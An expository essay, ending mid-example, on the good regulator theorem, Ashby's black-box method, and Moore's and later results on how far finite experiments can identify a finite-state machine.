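# The good regulator theorem and the limits of regulating black-box systems

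## The basic ideas: systems, regulators, entropy and models

The good regulator theorem is a result in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby (1970) published it in a paper whose title states the claim, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A regulator is anything that acts on a system to keep its outcomes within bounds or to reduce their spread. Examples include a thermostat, an automatic pilot and, in Conant and Ashby's view, a brain. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) had already examined what an observer can find out about a black box, a system that shows only its inputs and outputs. Together, the two works raise the questions of what anyone can learn about a system from outside it and what a regulator must know about a system to control it well.

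Ashby (1903–1972) came to cybernetics from medicine. According to the University of Illinois Archives' *W. Ross Ashby*, he studied medicine in London, worked as a clinical psychiatrist and research pathologist, and from 1928 relaxed by keeping a journal of ideas about the nervous system. In 1948 he successfully tested the homeostat, an electromechanical device that could adapt its own behaviour. He was directing research at a hospital in Gloucester when he wrote the 1956 book, and in its preface he says his purpose is to treat human patients, organisms "of fearful complexity". He later worked at the University of Illinois until 1970. Conant worked in the same university's Department of Information Engineering, in Chicago, and afterwards edited Ashby's papers as *Mechanisms of Intelligence* (1981).

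### What counts as a system

Ashby defined a system as a list of variables chosen by an investigator, who may change the list. He thought that pointing at a material object could not specify a system, because any object has endlessly many variables. A pendulum has a length and a position, but it also has a temperature, an electrical conductivity, some radioactivity and a population of bacteria, and nobody studies all of these.

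One list of variables is better than another if its present values determine the next ones. Ashby's example is a pendulum 40 cm long. The experimenter pulls it 30° to one side, lets go, and reads the angle every quarter of a second. The readings are 30°, 10° and –24°, where the minus sign marks the far side. On this evidence, 10° leads to –24°. To check, the experimenter pulls the pendulum to 10° and lets go, and a quarter of a second later it is at +3°, not –24°.

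So the same reading was followed by two different angles, and anyone who records only the angle cannot predict the next one. The list of variables is incomplete. In the first run the bob passed through 10° at speed, while in the second it started from rest. Adding the bob's mass to the list does not help, because the mass was the same both times. Adding angular velocity does help, because the angle and angular velocity together determine what both will be a quarter of a second later.

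Ashby saw the same kind of failure in much of the history of science. Rats on experimental diets behaved inconsistently until Gowland Hopkins discovered the importance of vitamins. Sometimes the missing variable is only a loose screw. When certainty is not available, an observer can put a probability on the list of variables. No one can predict the next colour on a roulette wheel, but the chance of red stays at about a half, so a system with this chance as its variable is perfectly predictable. Predictability is therefore a property of an object together with a list of variables, and calling a pendulum or a patient unpredictable is incomplete without giving the list.

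### Machines, and when two of them match

If a list of variables passes this test and each variable takes only a limited number of values, the whole system can be written as a table. Such a system is called a finite-state machine. It has a finite set of internal states, a set of inputs, a set of outputs and two rules. Given the present state and input, one rule determines the next state and the other determines the output.

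One of Ashby's examples has four states, *a* to *d*, and a three-position switch as its input. Each entry in the table is the next state.

| Switch | from *a* | from *b* | from *c* | from *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *c* | *d* | *d* | *b* |
| 2 | *b* | *a* | *d* | *c* |
| 3 | *d* | *c* | *d* | *b* |

If the machine starts at *c* with the switch at 1, it goes to *d* and then to *b*. If the switch is then turned to 2, the machine goes to *a* and back to *b*. Ashby insisted on distinguishing two kinds of change. The machine moves from state to state by itself, but only something outside it can move the switch and so change its whole way of behaving.

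This table has no outputs, so suppose that a lamp is lit when the machine is in *a* or *b* and dark when it is in *c* or *d*. With the switch at 1, someone who sees only the lamp will find that a dark lamp sometimes lights next (from *d*) and sometimes stays dark (from *c*). That person is in the same position as the experimenter who recorded only the pendulum's angle.

Two machines are *isomorphic* when a one-to-one renaming of states, inputs and outputs turns the table of one into the table of the other. For example, suppose that under a fixed input one machine goes from *a* to *a*, *b* to *c*, *c* to *d* and *d* to *c*, while another goes from *h* to *h*, *j* to *g*, *g* to *k* and *k* to *g*. Renaming *h*, *j*, *g* and *k* as *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* turns the second list into the first. Machines can be isomorphic without any physical likeness. Ashby described a heavy wheel that a spring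 turns in a trough of liquid, and an electrical circuit with a coil, a resistor and a capacitor. If the component values are suitably matched, any sequence of settings on the input dial produces the same sequence on the output dial in both, so an engineer who finds the wheel awkward to test can test the circuit instead.

A *homomorphism* is looser. It keeps a system's pattern of change but may merge some of its states. Ashby's example is a machine with five states:

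- *a* goes to *e*
- *b* stays at *b*
- *c* goes to *a*
- *d* goes to *b*
- *e* stays at *e*

Suppose an observer cannot tell *a* from *d*, or *b* from *e*. This observer sees three states: K (*a* or *d*), L (*c*) and M (*b* or *e*). K always goes to M, L always goes to K, and M stays where it is. The observer has lost detail but can still predict without error everything they can see. Now suppose a second observer lumps *a*, *b* and *c* together as P, and *d* and *e* as Q. P goes to Q when the machine is in *a*, but stays at P when it is in *b* or *c*. This merging is not a homomorphism, because the observer can no longer predict what follows P.

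Ashby concluded from this that partial knowledge can be complete in itself. Someone who knows only the four rules for multiplying odd and even numbers, such as even times odd is even, knows very little about multiplication but can always tell whether a product will be odd or even. Knowing four products from the ordinary multiplication table, such as 2 × 4 = 8, is not complete in this way, because further products such as 4 × 8 are missing. Similarly, a biologist who watches a bird build a nest is still doing science even if they ignore the firing of its neurons.

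### Regulation in five parts

Conant and Ashby borrowed their scheme for regulation from *Analytical Biology* (1950), a book by the science teacher Gerd Sommerhoff. The scheme has five parts, each a set of events or values. They illustrate it mainly with a hunter who shoots at a passing pheasant, and also with an airport.

| Part | Hunter | Airport |
|---|---|---|
| D, the disturbances | angle of the bird's flight, wind, light, the hunter's posture at that moment | snow, varying demand, mechanical emergencies |
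| S, events in the system | the motion of bird and gun | positions of aircraft, fuel left in their tanks |
| R, events in the regulator | what goes on in the hunter's brain | what goes on in the control tower |
| Z, all possible outcomes | hits and misses | everything that can happen there, good or bad |
| G, the good outcomes | hits | the good events among these |

In the first case, the regulator is only the hunter's brain. The gun is part of the system and the hunter's posture is one of the disturbances, because we treat a system as a chosen list of variables.

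Three mappings connect the parts. A disturbance *d* produces an event φ(*d*) in the system and an event ρ(*d*) in the regulator. A third mapping, ψ, takes these two events to an outcome. The regulator is good if the outcome, ψ(ρ(*d*), φ(*d*)), belongs to G for every disturbance *d* in D. For example, a hunter who always aims at the same patch of sky will occasionally hit a bird that happens to cross it. To hit every bird, the hunter has to adjust the aim to the bird, the wind and the light, in a way that suits the motion of the particular gun. The quantities need not be continuous, or even numerical.

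Conant and Ashby argued that a thermostat, although it never detects a cold draught directly, still receives information about it through the system, by reacting to the fall in temperature that the draught causes. They called this error-controlled regulation and thought it inferior, because an error has to occur before the regulator can correct it, so some variation in the outcome must remain. A regulator that detects the cause directly can, in principle, remove the variation altogether. Their example is a cow in a stream of icy air. Its brain temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin have already registered the cold and the animal has begun to produce more heat.

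### Entropy as a measure of success

Regulation can be judged by whether every outcome lands in G, which is a strict standard, or by whether the typical deviation of outcomes on a numerical scale is small. In their theorem, Conant and Ashby instead defined successful regulation as making the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), as small as possible. They chose entropy because it also works when outcomes are categories with no numerical order, such as the species of fish in a trawl.

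Entropy, in the sense that the mathematician Claude Shannon gave it, measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If the possible results have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ, then

H = –(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ log *p*ₙ).

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. Ashby calculated it for a set of British traffic lights, which show red for 25 seconds, red and yellow for 5, green for 25 and yellow for 5. A motorist who arrives at a random moment sees these with probabilities of about 0.42, 0.08, 0.42 and 0.08. The two long phases contribute 1.05 bits in total and the two short ones 0.58, so the entropy is 1.63 bits. If all four phases lasted equally long, it would be 2 bits, the maximum for four outcomes. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an outcome that is certain has an entropy of zero.

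If hit and miss are the only outcomes, a hunter who hits half the time has an outcome entropy of 1 bit. One who hits nine birds in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, and one who always hits or always misses has zero. Entropy measures how constant the outcomes are, without reference to G. In 1956 Ashby required a good thermostat to hold the temperature within close limits, and those limits had to be the ones somebody wanted. Minimal entropy secures only the first requirement, so the desired limits have to be specified separately.

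### What counts as a model

Regulation proved easier to define than "model". Conant and Ashby began with an undisputed case, a table-top replica of Chartres cathedral at about a hundredth of its size. A relief model of Switzerland is nearly as clear a case, though its maker may well have exaggerated the mountains. A subway map shows only the connections accurately. One can continue gradually to cases that only a mathematician could describe, and there is no natural boundary along the way between models and everything else.

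Conant and Ashby found that isomorphism, the seemingly obvious way to make "model" precise, also has many versions outside the branch of mathematics where it began. They warned that with so many definitions available, a writer could make almost any assertion true, including the one in their own title, by picking the right one. For the theorem, they chose a weak definition, in which a regulator is a model of a system if its actions are a function of the system's states. Each state then determines what the regulator does, though several states may lead to the same action. The regulator doesn't need to contain a picture of the system or be able to predict what the system will do next.

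### Why opaque systems might seem beyond control

Conant and Ashby presented their conclusion as substantial, writing that the theorem made model-making compulsory rather than optional and that there could no longer be any question about whether the brain models its environment. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) traces the theorem's influence on control theory and present-day cognitive science, and *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) rebuilds it in terms of computer programs.

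Together with Ashby's earlier work, the theorem suggests a discouraging argument. Studying a black box yields information only up to a certain amount and, Ashby wrote, "cannot possibly be made to give more". Even a complete account of the box's behaviour does not determine its internal connections, because indefinitely many mechanisms can produce the same behaviour. Yet by the theorem of 1970, anyone who wants to regulate the box well must have a model of it, and because the box is sealed, that model can come only from its inputs and outputs. If no one can learn from these what the system is, then it seems that no one can obtain the model or regulate the system well. The argument would apply to anything that people have to manage from outside, including the brains and societies that Ashby hoped cybernetics would help to treat.

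## Ashby's black box: what observation of a sealed system yields

Ashby begins the sixth chapter of his 1956 book with a secret, sealed bomb-sight that has developed a fault. Somebody has to decide, without opening it, whether to return it for repair or scrap it. Telephone engineers had a similar difficulty when they ran tests within working machinery that they did not want to dismantle. Ashby thought the problem extended well beyond electrical engineering. A clinician who questions a patient with aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage, also works from inputs and outputs, as does a child learning what a door handle does to a hidden latch.

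Ashby imagines a box that has just fallen from a flying saucer, so nobody knows anything about it. An experimenter chooses what to do to it and what to measure, and writes down what happens. At 11.18 the experimenter does nothing and the box hums at 240 cycles per second. At 11.19 the experimenter pushes a switch marked K and the note rises to 480. At 11.20 the experimenter accidentally pushes a button marked "!" and the box becomes 20°C hotter. Every investigation of a black box produces a timed list of inputs and outputs like this one. Ashby concluded that re-coding the list yields everything anyone can learn about the box, "all that, and nothing more".

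This is close to a truism once the experimenter has chosen the inputs and outputs, but it has consequences. If the record conflicts with an expert's expectations, the experimenter should accept the record. Skill in choosing tests is also worthless at the start, because someone who knows nothing about the box has no reason to prefer one test to another and may as well choose by throwing a die.

Prior knowledge changes that, as one of Ashby's exercises brings out. Two boxes look alike, and each has a numerical input *a* and a numerical output *x*. At each step one box changes *x* to *x* + 1 – *a*, and the other changes it to (1 + *a*)*x* – 2 + *a*. The labels have fallen off. Setting *a* to 0 identifies the boxes in one step, because *x* rises by 1 in one of them and falls by 2 in the other. Setting *a* to 1 is a poorer test, since if *x* happens to be 1 it stays at 1 in both. One step is enough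 here only because the observer already knows that there are two candidates. (Edward Moore's theorems, also from 1956, deal with much larger classes of candidates.)

### From a record to a table

Ashby's worked example has two input states, α and β, and four output states, *f*, *g*, *h* and *j*. The record has 17 steps, each giving the input and the output at that moment:

α*g*, α*j*, α*f*, α*f*, α*f*, β*f*, β*h*, β*h*, α*h*, α*j*, β*f*, α*h*, β*j*, β*f*, α*h*, β*j*, α*f*

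To re-code it, the observer notes which output followed each pair. Output *j* followed the first pair, α*g*, and *f* followed the second, α*j*. The 17 steps contain 16 such transitions, which sort as follows.

| Input | after *f* | after *g* | after *h* | after *j* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | *f* (3 times) | *j* (once) | *j* (3 times) | *f* (twice) |
| β | *h* (3 times) | never observed | *h* (twice) | *f* (twice) |

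Wherever a cell has more than one observation, the observations agree. So throughout the record, the box behaved like a machine, in the sense that its present output and input together determined its next output. The observer can now use the table to predict the box's behavior without guessing what is inside. If the box is at *f*, the inputs β, α, α should take it to *h*, then *j*, then back to *f*.

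A record of a system's outputs doesn't always show what will come next. In another of Ashby's exercises, a system with a single input state produces the outputs D, G, A, H, C, L, H, C, L, H, C, F, C. The first two times C is followed by L, and the third time by F, so C alone does not determine the next output. The observer can record more variables or settle for probabilities. A chemist, for example, may find that a reaction becomes predictable after allowing for traces of chloride. If no added variable helps, long stretches of the record may still show that C leads to L with a fixed probability, a pattern mathematicians call a Markov chain. An observer who knows only the probabilities can't say what the box will do next, but they may be enough for someone who cares about its long-run behavior.

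### States that occur only once

Longer observation would not have filled the empty cell in the table. From *f*, *h* and *j*, both inputs lead only to *f*, *h* or *j*, so once the box has left *g*, neither α nor β can bring it back. The observer had one chance to test *g* and used it on α, which left no way to find out what β would have done. Even the move from *g* to *j* rests on a single observation that nobody can repeat. Two pages later Ashby prints the table with an *f* in the empty cell, but the observer could not have learned this from the 17 steps.

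Ashby called such states inaccessible and thought them very common. One of his examples is a new type of enemy mine that explodes during investigation. Another is an animal that learns, because no simple manipulation returns it to its untrained state. Psychologists solve this by using another animal, which works because they usually want to know about the species. It works less well for a clinician with one patient, or for anyone studying a national economy. Without a fresh specimen, the observer can either confine the study to states that the box revisits, here *f*, *h* and *j*, or look for an additional input that might lead back to *g*.

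This matters more for control in some cases than in others. Nobody needs to know how to manage Ashby's box at *g*, because the box will never return to that state. With the mine, the investigator would learn what not to do from an observation that is also the last one possible. Observing for longer does not help in such a case, but a second mine might, as might knowledge from a source other than this box's record.

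### What behaviour leaves open about the wiring

Even when the table is complete and every entry has been confirmed many times, the observer does not know how the box is built. Ashby's example uses relays, which are electrically operated switches. Suppose a circuit conducts if and only if relays X and Y are both energised. The obvious design puts a contact from each relay in series, so that both have to close. Another design puts a contact that closes when X is energised in series with a parallel pair, in which one contact opens when X is energised and the other closes when Y is. If X is off, the first contact blocks the current. If X is on, the first contact closes and one branch of the pair opens, so the circuit conducts only if Y is energised. This circuit behaves the same as the first. Claude Shannon had shown that indefinitely many networks can produce any given behaviour.

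The pattern of connections an observer finds in a system depends on the inputs and outputs chosen. A radio set, for example, has one pattern for an electrician and another for a mechanic, because an insulator joins two parts firmly while keeping them electrically apart. With their mechanisms covered, Ashby's spring-driven wheel and the matching electrical circuit are "indistinguishable throughout an infinite number of tests". In Ashby's terms, an observer can identify a mechanism from the table only up to an isomorphism.

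This limit differs in kind from the missing entry at *g*, where the observer cannot make a prediction without a further fact about behaviour. An observer may know everything about the behaviour and still be unable to identify the mechanism, because all the rival mechanisms give the same predictions. Someone who only wants to move the output dial to 5 doesn't need to know whether a wheel or a coil is moving it. Ashby saw this as an advantage, since a mathematician can predict either machine by solving the differential equation that both obey.

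Ashby also warned that an isomorphism may hold only over a certain range, and outside it, ignorance of the mechanism can cause problems. If the room warms, the liquid that slows the wheel may become thinner while the circuit behaves much as before. Turning the input dial would not have revealed this difference, because temperature was not among the inputs. An unknown mechanism therefore does not by itself rule out good control when the tested inputs are the only ones that matter. The argument that it does is stronger when something else may begin to affect the box.

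### Boxes too large to study in full

Filling in a table takes at least one observation per cell, and the number of cells grows very fast as inputs and outputs are added. A box with ten on-off switches and twenty lamps has about a thousand input states and a million output states, so its table has about a billion cells. Even if the method is sound in principle, it is impractical for a brain or a society.

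Ashby advised seeking less than a full description of a system's behaviour. Newton's theory in principle determines how a cluster of 20,000 stars will move, but an astronomer who obtained every trajectory would soon realise that volumes of numbers were not what was wanted. The astronomer is more likely to want to know whether the cluster will contract into a ball or spread out into a disc. Mathematicians since Henri Poincaré have developed methods that answer such questions without calculating every path, and Ashby hoped that psychologists would find similar ones for the brain.

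The tool Ashby developed furthest was the homomorphism, a merging of states that leaves the system predictable. Not every merging does this. In one example machine, state *a* goes to *b*, *b* stays where it is, and *c* and *d* alternate. The four states can be grouped in 15 ways, including leaving them all separate, and Ashby lists the six that keep the machine predictable. One of these merges all four states, so an observer who uses it can make only the true but useless statement that the machine persists.

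Two good simplifications of the same object can also seem to contradict each other. In one of Ashby's examples, *h* and *k* alternate, *j* and *l* alternate, and *m* leads to *l*. An observer who distinguishes all five states reports that the machine always ends up in one of two cycles. Another observer, who merges *h*, *j*, *k* and *l* into a single state, reports that the machine leaves *m* and then stays in the merged state. Both are right, because they are describing different systems in Ashby's sense. But the second description would not help someone who needed to stop the alternation between *h* and *k*, because it leaves that alternation out. A simplification has to preserve the distinctions that the observer's purpose depends on, and it can be predictable without doing so.

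An observer can also work out the behaviour of a large system from its parts, given a complete table for each box and knowledge of how the boxes' outputs feed one another's inputs. Ashby used this to make "emergent" properties less mysterious. People find it surprising that ammonia and hydrogen chloride, both gases, combine into a solid. Ashby attributed this surprise to incomplete knowledge of the parts, since "it is a gas" describes a molecule far less fully than a table of its responses to every force the other molecule could exert on it. This is convincing, but nobody has the complete tables for most large systems, and Ashby accepted that predictions from incomplete ones may fail. For example, chemists spent years looking for whatever makes a rubber molecule contract, although a single molecule does not contract. Rubber shortens because its molecules jostle one another, much as the ends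 of a rope stretched out on a crowded beach soon move closer together.

### Memory and the hidden part of the state

So far the observer could see the box's whole state on its dials, but usually some dials are missing. Ashby imagines a box with two interacting parts, A and Z, and an input that affects both. Part A shows behavior B only when the input is α and Z is in state *y*. Z is in state *y* only if the input was μ one step earlier.

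An observer who can see Z can explain the behaviour by present conditions alone, since B occurs when the input is α and Z is at *y*. An observer who cannot see Z finds that α only sometimes produces B, but can still predict the behaviour fully by looking back one step, since B occurs whenever α immediately follows μ. This second observer will say that the box has a memory, while the first will see no need to assume one.

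Ashby concluded that observers invoke memory to fill the gap when they cannot see part of a system's present state, so memory is not simply something the system has. For example, a visitor sees a friend's dog rush to a corner and cringe as a car passes, and is baffled until the friend explains that a car ran the dog over six months ago. The accident accounts for the behaviour, but so would the present state of the dog's brain, if anyone could inspect it. Likewise, a pendulum reading of 10° determines the next reading if the previous one is known to be 30°, because the earlier angle stands in for the missing velocity.

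Memory is still real, because something in the dog did change, and a calculating machine's tape is magnetised one way or the other. But whether the explanation has to mention the past depends on the observer. Looking back at the record works in Ashby's box because the earlier input fixes the state of Z exactly. It fails if the hidden part depends on something that happened before the record began, or on an influence that nobody recorded. The visitor, for example, could not have explained the dog's behaviour from that afternoon's events alone.

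Nizami (2020), in *Glanville's 'Black Box'*, quotes an example from the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster, who called a machine trivial if the same input always gives the same output. His non-trivial machine has two hidden states and takes letters as inputs. A run of A's gives zeros and a run of U's gives ones. Then S gives 1, but a second S gives 0, because each S switches the machine to its other state. Entering U, S, A produces either 111 or 000, depending on the starting state. This looks erratic to an observer who expects each letter to have a fixed output, but one who keeps a record of what came before can at least spot the alternation.

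### Whether every object is a black box

Near the end of the chapter, Ashby claims that all real objects are black boxes and that people have been dealing with black boxes all their lives. This includes a bicycle, whose rider can see every link between pedal and wheel but not the forces between atoms that hold the metal together. A child learns to ride by finding out that pressing the pedals makes the wheels go round. For Ashby, black box theory was the theory of real objects, with particular attention to what information reaches the observer and how. He regarded science as concerned first with co-ordinating what various observers find, and only then, if at all, with what a system "really" is.

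Ranulph Glanville, a professor of architecture and cybernetics, took this further. In *Inside Every White Box There Are Two Black Boxes Trying to Get Out* (1982), he called a box black when an observer does not know what is going on inside it, and white when the observer *believes* that he knows. By *Behaving Well* (2003), he had come to regard the box itself as the observer's invention, a "phantasm". Someone notices a change, imagines a box where it occurs, and so divides one stream of events into an input and an output. "Whitening" the box means constructing an explanation that works, and Glanville thought anyone who mistook that explanation for the real mechanism had forgotten why they invented the box. He added that the observer may equally be a black box to the box.

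The same reasoning applies to regulation. Glanville, in *Second Order Cybernetics*, notes that in a thermostatic system the sensor switches the heater on and off, but the heater's warmth also switches the sensor. He argues that an observer decides which of them to call the controller. He is right that each acts on the other, but the roles look less arbitrary once somebody has said which outcomes are wanted, since people install heaters to keep a room warm, not to control a switch.

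An obvious objection is that boxes can be opened. Nizami observes that an engineer's black box is a physical object with a lid, and that even a program whose behaviour baffles its makers has code they can read. Moore, who forbade the experimenters in his theorems to look inside, called the ban "a somewhat artificial restriction". Nizami also complains that Glanville changed his account without explaining why. In Glanville's 1982 version, box and observer could gradually whiten each other, but in his later papers they never fully could. Nizami suggests that the early version fits trivial machines, which probing leaves unchanged, and that the later one fits machines that change with each test.

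The Ashby Box, which Ashby built for his seminars, is a good test of the dispute. It was a small metal case with two switches and two lamps, and the lamps followed the switches in no obvious way. In a chapter of *Frictions*, Fischer and Cretu (2023) tried to work out, without opening it, how it might be made. At any moment, such a box matches the four switch settings to the four lamp patterns in one of 256 possible ways. Von Foerster had put the total number of possible machines at 10¹²⁶, which is roughly 256 multiplied by itself 52 times, so they inferred 52 internal states. A rotary switch common in old telephone exchanges has 52 positions. They wired one up at random, made it advance with each flip of a switch, and found the result as baffling as the original. They calculated that predicting it fully would require almost 422 bits of information, made up of 8 bits for each of the 52 positions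 (416 in total) and another 5.7 for the rotor's current position.

They overstate the case, at least for their replica, when they say the device seems forever enigmatic without that information. Its rotor advances one position whichever switch moves, and returns to its starting position after 52 moves. An observer who suspected this could track the rotor by counting moves, and record the lamps for each of the four switch settings at each position. That makes 208 entries of 2 bits each, or 416 bits, which someone outside the box could collect in an afternoon with a notebook. At the beginning, though, the observer can't be sure that there are 52 positions and not 5,000. Opening the box is also not the only way to control it. *Learning the Ashby Box* (Cretu, 2019) presents a controller for this class of machines that builds and rebuilds its own rules from its interactions with the box.

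Fischer and Cretu concede that the Ashby Box and their copies can in principle be opened and analysed. They reply that any whitening remains a provisional conjecture, since even simple mechanisms need occasional oiling to keep working as expected. This is true, but it applies equally to a clock with its back off, so the problem is not specific to sealed boxes. Ashby's framework deals with the objection more simply. Opening a box adds new dials, and a new set of inputs and outputs makes a new box, with a longer record and more to learn from it. His limit holds for whatever set of dials the observer has at the time, and he asked his readers to accept the casing "at least temporarily".

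## What a finite number of tests can and cannot establish

Ashby's method leaves open how many tests it takes to fill in a black box's table, and whether an observer can ever know that the table is complete. Edward F. Moore, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, addressed both questions in "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines", also published in 1956. He proved that no finite experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. Writers often repeat only this result, but Moore also proved that a finite experiment is enough if the experimenter knows certain things about the machine beforehand.

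Moore's machines are finite-state machines in which each state has a fixed output. The experimenter alternately reads the output and enters an input, and may choose each input based on what has happened so far. Usually the experimenter has only one copy of the machine, but Moore also considered experiments on several copies that all start in the same state.

### A starting state that no single experiment reveals

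The observer in Moore's first theorem knows much more than most of Ashby's observers. They already have the machine's complete table and only want to find out which state the machine started in. Moore's example machine has four states.

| State | Output | Next state after input 0 | Next state after input 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | D | C |
| B | 0 | A | C |
| C | 0 | D | D |
| D | 1 | B | B |

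No two states behave the same way. D outputs 1, while the others output 0. Input 0 distinguishes A from B, because it takes A to D and B to A. Input 0 also distinguishes B from C, and input 1 distinguishes A from C.

With one copy of the machine, the experimenter can choose only one first input. Suppose the output at the start is 0, so the machine is in A, B or C. If the experimenter enters 0, both A and C lead to D, and no later output can show which of them it was. If the experimenter enters 1, both A and B lead to C, and no later output can distinguish A from B. Moore offered this as a discrete analogue of Heisenberg's uncertainty principle. With a second copy in the same starting state, the experimenter can identify that state by entering 0 in one copy and 1 in the other. The resulting outputs, in that order, are 1 and 0 for A, 0 and 0 for B, and 1 and 1 for C.

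This ignorance matters little to someone who wants to control the machine. After input 0, an output of 1 means that the machine is now in D, and an output of 0 means that it is now in A. From there, the table can be used to predict its response to any further inputs. Moore proved that for any machine with *n* states, all distinguishable, some experiment of at most *n*(*n* – 1)/2 steps determines which state the machine is in at the end. A doctor may need the starting state to work out how a patient first fell ill, but may not need it to choose the next treatment.

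### An impostor for every experiment

In the second theorem, the observer doesn't have the table. Moore showed that for any machine and any experiment on it, some other machine would have given the same results. His proof constructs such a machine.

A lamp has two states, off (output 0) and on (output 1). Input 1 switches it to the other state, and input 0 leaves it unchanged. An experimenter will take three readings. The impostor is a machine with eight states, made of four copies of the lamp's two states arranged in a row of pairs. Each input does what it would do to the lamp and also moves the machine to the next pair. The outputs match the lamp's in the first three pairs and are reversed in the fourth. The fourth pair leads back to the first, though the proof doesn't depend on this.

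If both machines start off and the experimenter enters 0, 1, 0, the readings are as follows.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Impostor | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Three readings cannot distinguish the two machines, whatever the inputs, even if the experiment is repeated on fresh copies. A fourth reading does distinguish them, but four readings would not rule out a similar machine with five pairs of states. In general, for any machine with *n* states, there is a different machine with *n*(*k* + 1) states that gives the same results in every experiment of *k* readings but can be distinguished by one more reading. This is why Moore thought that no experiment could identify "a completely unknown machine".

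An impostor that matches the lamp for a million readings has 2,000,002 states but needs little hardware. Twenty on-off elements can count past a million, so the impostor needs only the lamp's own switch and a small counter, which is less than any digital watch contains.

### What changes when the number of states is known

Moore's ninth theorem is the less familiar half. It applies to machines with a known number of states that meet two further conditions. The machine must be strongly connected, meaning that from every state some sequence of inputs leads to every other. It must also be in reduced form, meaning that no two of its states behave alike. For any such machine with *n* states, *m* inputs and *p* outputs, a single copy and an experiment of at most

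*n*^(*nm* + 2) × *p*^*n* / *n*!

steps are enough to tell it from all the others in the class.

For three states, two inputs and two outputs, the bound is 3⁸ × 2³ / 6, or 8,748 steps. The transition table has six cells with three possible entries each, so there are 3⁶ = 729 ways to fill it in. There are eight ways to assign outputs to the three states, which makes 5,832 machines. The states can be named in six different orders without changing a machine's behaviour, so at most 972 distinct machines remain. Multiplying by *n*², here 9, gives the bound.

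The experiment can be finite because the experimenter can work by elimination. The experimenter starts with a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a machine and a state it might be in. As long as candidates from two different machines remain, some sequence of inputs would make them give different outputs. Entering that sequence rules out at least one candidate. Repeating this process eventually leaves only one machine.

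The strong-connection condition rules out the problem in Ashby's example, where state *g* could never recur once the box had left it and the observer was stuck with an empty cell. The reduced-form condition sets aside differences that no experiment could detect, such as a spare state that duplicates another. The experimenter still ends up with a table, not a wiring diagram, so Ashby's limit on identifying mechanisms stands. Engineers rely on a similar assumption about size when they assume they know a linear system's order, which is how many numbers make up its state.

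The impostor lamp meets both conditions, so an experimenter who knew that the box had eight states could detect it. Moore's upper bound for eight states, two inputs and two outputs is about 114 trillion steps. Four readings would be enough if the lamp and this impostor were the only candidates, but that does not guarantee that a cleverer experimenter could always avoid such long tests.

Moore used a combination lock to show that a machine with few states can still take a very long time to identify. The lock has seven states and takes the ten digits as inputs. In each of the first six states, the right digit moves it forward and any wrong digit sends it back to the start. The bolt opens in the seventh. The experimenter knows everything about the lock except its six-digit combination. Each press completes at most one new run of six digits, so trying all million runs takes at least 1,000,005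 presses. Skill doesn't help, because every failure looks the same and shows only that one run was wrong. At one press a second, the worst case takes more than eleven days, and adding one digit to the combination raises that to nearly four months. The difficulty comes from how the states are arranged, since the transition tables of many other seven-state machines could be worked out in a few dozen steps.

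### Can the next output always be a surprise?

Chris Fields drew broad conclusions from Moore's second theorem. In *Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (2012), he concluded that observation can put a lower limit on the number of a system's states but never an upper one. He put it more strongly in *Building the Observer into the System* (2016), writing that "the very next output from any black box can be a complete surprise". Like an alarm clock or a time bomb, the box might count to some large number and then start behaving entirely differently. He also argued that an observer cannot show where the box ends, because no finite series of tests can prove that it is independent of the engineer's heartbeat or the phases of the moon.

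This claim is correct about what a record alone can prove, and the impostor lamp is an example. But "can" here means only that the record does not rule out a surprise. Moore's theorem does not give the probability of an impostor, and it no longer applies once the observer knows an upper limit on the number of states.

A limit on the number of states can let a finite test rule out any later change in output under a fixed input. Suppose a box has at most 1,000 states and we hold its input fixed. If it gives the same output 1,001 times in a row, it must have been in some state twice. From then on it can only repeat the same loop of states, all of which give that output. No hidden clock can change the output while the input stays the same, so Fields's sentence is false for this box.

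Every physical device may have a limited number of states, but for most real devices that number is too large for the same argument to be useful. A box with only 100 on-off elements may have 2¹⁰⁰ states. At a billion readings a second, an observer would need about forty trillion years to rule out a late change this way.

Knowing where a box came from is often more useful. Someone who has a lamp's circuit diagram and can see that the lamp contains no counter has good reason to dismiss the impostor after a few readings. Fields excludes this case by defining a black box as a system about which no observer has any information beyond the record, apart from hypotheses. He could fairly add that our confidence in diagrams also rests on finite observations, but, as with the Ashby Box, that kind of doubt isn't specific to sealed boxes.

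Simplicity is a weaker defence. Fields allows an observer to adopt the simpler machine as a hypothesis, and it seems natural to prefer a two-state lamp to an impostor with two million states. How much simpler the lamp is depends on the measure, since the impostor has a million times as many states but needs about twenty more components. An observer can use simplicity to choose a hypothesis, but that doesn't make the hypothesis safe to rely on, especially if somebody may have put a timer in the box on purpose.

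Fields's conclusion is milder than his sentence about surprise suggests. He stressed in his 2012 paper that Moore's theorem doesn't prevent anyone from building models or designing experiments around them. It does rule out treating a model as complete because it has fitted the observations so far. Someone can still manage a black box within that limit, provided they have another reason to expect the model to hold or a way of coping when it fails.

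### Learning with a teacher

Computer scientists later looked for more efficient ways to identify a machine. *Canonical Algebraic Generators in Automata Learning* (2023) describes these results in order. After Moore, Dana Angluin proved that a learner who knows the number of states can find the right machine in finite time, although the number of tests may grow exponentially with the number of states. She then considered learners that could ask other kinds of questions.

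Her best-known algorithm, L*, uses two kinds of query. In a *membership query*, the learner enters a sequence of inputs and sees how the box responds. In an *equivalence query*, the learner proposes a complete machine and asks whether it matches the box. If it doesn't, the learner receives a *counterexample*, an input sequence on which the two differ. *Active Automata Learning with Advice* (2025) describes the procedure as a loop in which the learner builds a machine from membership queries, submits it, and uses any counterexample to refine it.

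For example, suppose a box has one button and a lamp that is lit at the start and again after every third press. The learner finds the lamp lit after no presses, dark after one and dark after two. These observations fit a machine with two states, in which the first press turns the lamp off for good. The learner proposes this machine and receives three presses as a counterexample, because the lamp then comes back on. For each situation, the learner now also records what one further press does.

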